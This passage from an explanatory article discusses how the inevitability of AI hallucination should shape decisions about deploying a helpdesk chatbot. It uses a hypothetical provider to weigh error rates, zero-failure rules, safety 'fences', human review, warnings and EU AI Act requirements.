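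A vendor could also use inevitability as an excuse for a poor product. Mondaq's *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong*, an article for a legal audience, states that because generative AI errors aren't conventional software defects, they cannot be "engineered out". That may be fair if it means that a general-purpose chatbot can't be made free of errors. But the invented provider eliminates 1,000 of its 1,140 daily errors just by passing the harder questions to staff, so a vendor who says that errors are unavoidable should still have to say how many to expect.

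The manager who wanted to cancel the project is making a similar mistake. Cancelling it would avoid 140 errors a day but give up 5,600 points. Staff also make mistakes, and IMDA suggests human performance as one possible standard. If staff get 3% of routine questions wrong, they would make 210 errors on the same 7,000 questions. The manager could still have a good reason to refuse, such as a test showing that the assistant was right only 85% of the time, but that reason would be based on measured accuracy, not the theorem.

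Suppose the provider's lawyers require the assistant never to give a customer a wrong answer. The assistant could comply by never answering, or perhaps by only reading out entries from the billing database, as long as the database is right. If it answers any other questions, no finite test could show that it complies. A more useful rule would set a maximum error rate, specify how confident the provider must be that the assistant meets it, and include a way for customers to get mistakes corrected.

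Requiring zero failures can still be sensible for a particular test. IMDA recommends it for content that breaks the law and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm, though it acknowledges that an application may still fail in unusual cases after passing. IMDA also describes Litmus, a service that tests Singapore government chatbots with 1,600 prompts. By default, 95% of the responses must be safe, so a chatbot could pass with 80 unsafe ones. But a single failure in a high-stakes case, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation.

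### Should a model make safety-critical decisions alone?

Xu and colleagues advise against automating any safety-critical decision with a language model unless the model has external aids such as programmed rules, a knowledge base or human control. They call this a "direct corollary" of their conclusion that models trained only on examples will hallucinate when used as general problem solvers.

The theorem doesn't rule out a model that makes a particular safety decision correctly every time. Suppose a model's only job is to read one of 1,000 pressure settings and decide whether to open a valve. With any randomness in the model switched off, engineers could try all 1,000 settings and confirm that it always decides correctly. The theorem still applies, because the model fails to match some other ground truth, but that failure doesn't affect the valve. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their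 paper doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Those problems probably include most of the safety decisions people would want to give a model.

The advice is still good for most systems, because engineers can rarely test every case and measured error rates are often too high. Suppose ten of the provider's routine questions each day are about safety, such as what to do when a router starts smoking. At 98% accuracy, the assistant would give a dangerous answer about once every five days. Those errors would hardly affect the average score over 7,000 questions.

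Xu and colleagues recommend "fences", lists of critical tasks that people should never fully automate with language models. The provider could add a simple program that looks for words such as "smoke" and "burning", shows a fixed safety message and connects the customer to a person. The program might miss a message saying that the router "smells funny", so it needs testing as well.

Government agencies have given similar advice without using the theorem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers computers that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions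 and a hallucination could give operators false information.

The guidance also recommends deciding in advance how poor the AI's output must get before operators switch back to a system without AI. Operators should know how the AI can fail and how many false alarms it gives for each real event. For example, if a pump fails on one day in 1,000 and the AI gives a false alarm on 1% of the other days, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. They accept that nobody can reduce risk to zero, and ask operators to plan for the AI's failures.

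Human reviewers also miss errors. Roche (2026), in *Human Oversight Can No Longer Protect Customers From AI Hallucinations*, reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged AI-generated errors in a federal court filing, even though its work is heavily reviewed. If the provider asked staff to approve every routine answer, they would read 49 correct answers for each wrong one and could easily stop looking closely. The provider can measure how many errors staff catch by slipping known ones into the queue.

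A warning that answers may be wrong is probably weaker still. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, a research review published in June 2026 distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. People can know a chatbot makes mistakes and still not check its answers. They may also trust a company's official chatbot more than a general-purpose one. The provider shouldn't lower its nine-point penalty just because it has added a warning.

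European law also allows some risk to remain. The EU AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, which probably don't include an ordinary helpdesk. Under the text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible and control those they can't eliminate. The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". That is stricter than accepting errors as inevitable because of a theorem, but it doesn't require a system that never fails.

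The Act also says that the instructions for a system should state how well it is expected to perform. The internet provider could voluntarily state that its assistant answers only routine questions and got 980 out of 1,000 right in the latest test, and that staff handle everything else.
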